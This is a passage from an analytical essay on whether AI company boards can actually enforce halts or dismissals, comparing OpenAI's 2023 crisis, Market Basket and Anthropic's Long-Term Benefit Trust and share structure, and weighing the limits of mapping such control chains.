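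Now suppose the board halts an important model for three months. The company has a 90% chance of complying if the board's power is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the halt lasts, the chance that the power is real rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. All these figures are invented, but they help show why the two delays Kolter described are hard to interpret without knowing how much OpenAI lost from them.

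A dismissal is harder to rehearse than a halt because a board can't dismiss someone as a drill, but it can test parts of the chain. A chief executive can take a month's leave while a deputy runs the company, and directors can ask a possible successor in confidence whether they would serve. Market Basket's directors came close to a full test in 2025, when they saw the stores run without Demoulas for more than three months before dismissing him. If the staff had walked out during that time, the directors could still have brought him back, though doing so would probably have weakened their own authority.

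The rule therefore seems right for grading evidence but wrong as advice to use every power. A mapper should mark an unused power "untested" and not take that to mean "weak". Rosenbacke and colleagues partly agree, since they accept an honest statement that no test has happened. They also consider the number of stops a poor measure of control, and prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone objected.

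### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a useful second case because its founders and an independent trust share formal power over its board. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker). The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

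Anthropic's seven founders have a far larger share of the votes than of the company's stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven together therefore own roughly 10%.

Suppose the decision is to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The board presumably has the legal right to do this, as in most Delaware companies. The trust can't dismiss him itself, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the prospectus it has no authority over daily management or strategy. But the four directors the trust elects could dismiss him if they all agreed.

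In early October 2026 the trust's directors could not have done it alone, because one of the trust's four seats was empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted three directors elected by the trust and three others, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust's three directors would have needed one more vote, just as OpenAI's three outside directors needed Sutskever's. The trust could add that vote by filling the empty seat.

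The founders' 50.1% does not let them replace the trust's directors. But the company has created a class of shares that lets employees vote on what the prospectus calls "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff formally share that power and might be able to help reverse a dismissal by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave.

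The founders would also need to stay united. Lichtenberg explains that unless a majority of them agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. A dispute about one of the seven might divide the others, and investors could then decide the vote.

The entries for cooperation and outside options look much like OpenAI's. Anthropic is also based in San Francisco, so its researchers can leave for a competitor, and the other six founders could leave with them. Amazon and Google hold mostly nonvoting shares but supply much of the company's computing. A successor would need all of these people and firms to keep working with Anthropic.

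The entry for information is shorter. loops reports that the company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But neither the trust's agreement nor a voting agreement that may bind it was public in early October. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trust powerless in practice, even if nobody intended that.

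The trust has appointed directors, but there is no publicly known case of it removing one or of its directors trying to dismiss the chief executive. A map of this decision would therefore show strong evidence for the trust's right to choose most of the board and weak evidence about who would cooperate with a dismissal, and it would label the dismissal itself "untested".

Even the second step of the procedure is difficult for a different decision, such as halting a model's release. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", an uncertainty that a diagram cannot remove.

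### Is the method too closely fitted to OpenAI?

The procedure covers staff, suppliers and job offers, which are what defeated OpenAI's directors. It is easy to design a map that explains an event after it has happened, and a single case is as weak a basis for a general method as for a general conclusion.

Most parts of the procedure are older than the event, however, including Leveson's approach and the economic work on exit threats. The procedure also produces different results for different organisations. For Market Basket in 2014, the third step would have added shoppers and food suppliers, who had no real equivalent in OpenAI's crisis. For the closure of IZA, it would have shown that the foundation needed hardly anyone's cooperation to stop paying.

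This is encouraging but isn't a proper test, because the results of those cases were also known in advance. Market Basket shows another limit, since its 2014 and 2025 maps would have had mostly the same arrows, yet the 2014 dismissal failed and the 2025 one lasted. To tell the two cases apart, a mapper would have had to judge how willing the staff still were to walk out, which even the company's directors found hard.

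A fair test would have people draw maps for many companies, predict which boards could make a dismissal last, and register their predictions before any dismissal happened. This would take a long time, because the cases that matter most are the dismissals that meet serious resistance. If one in twenty does, a hundred dismissals would supply only about five such cases. Until somebody runs such a test, the procedure is best used as a checklist of what to find out, not as a way to forecast results.

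### Is informal influence too fluid to chart?

Loyalties at OpenAI changed so quickly that any chart of who supported whom would soon have been out of date. Murati, for example, went from replacing Altman to trying to bring him back within three days.

*Engineering a Safer World* accepts that control structures always change, especially when they include people, and calls for checks that they still work. Formal powers change too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), published three weeks before Altman's dismissal, describes a trust whose power to elect directors was due to grow in stages. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the stages depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. A control chain drawn in 2023 would now be wrong about legal powers as well as people's loyalties.

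The best response is to chart what changes slowly. In November 2023 Murati's next move was very hard to predict, but the staff's freedom to leave had not changed for years, and Microsoft had acquired its licence and computers over time. A mapper can date each entry and check it again when something relevant happens, such as a planned share sale, a new computing contract or a director's resignation. Recounting the votes after each departure from OpenAI's board in 2023 would have shown when four directors became enough to dismiss the chief executive.

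Some influence will still escape the map. No outsider could have recorded in advance whom Altman would call or text that weekend.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a published governance map "also shows where to apply pressure". Someone who wanted to reverse a board's decision could use it to work out which managers to call first and how much it would cost to hire the staff. A board might therefore publish its legal powers and any test results, but keep its notes on people's outside options private.
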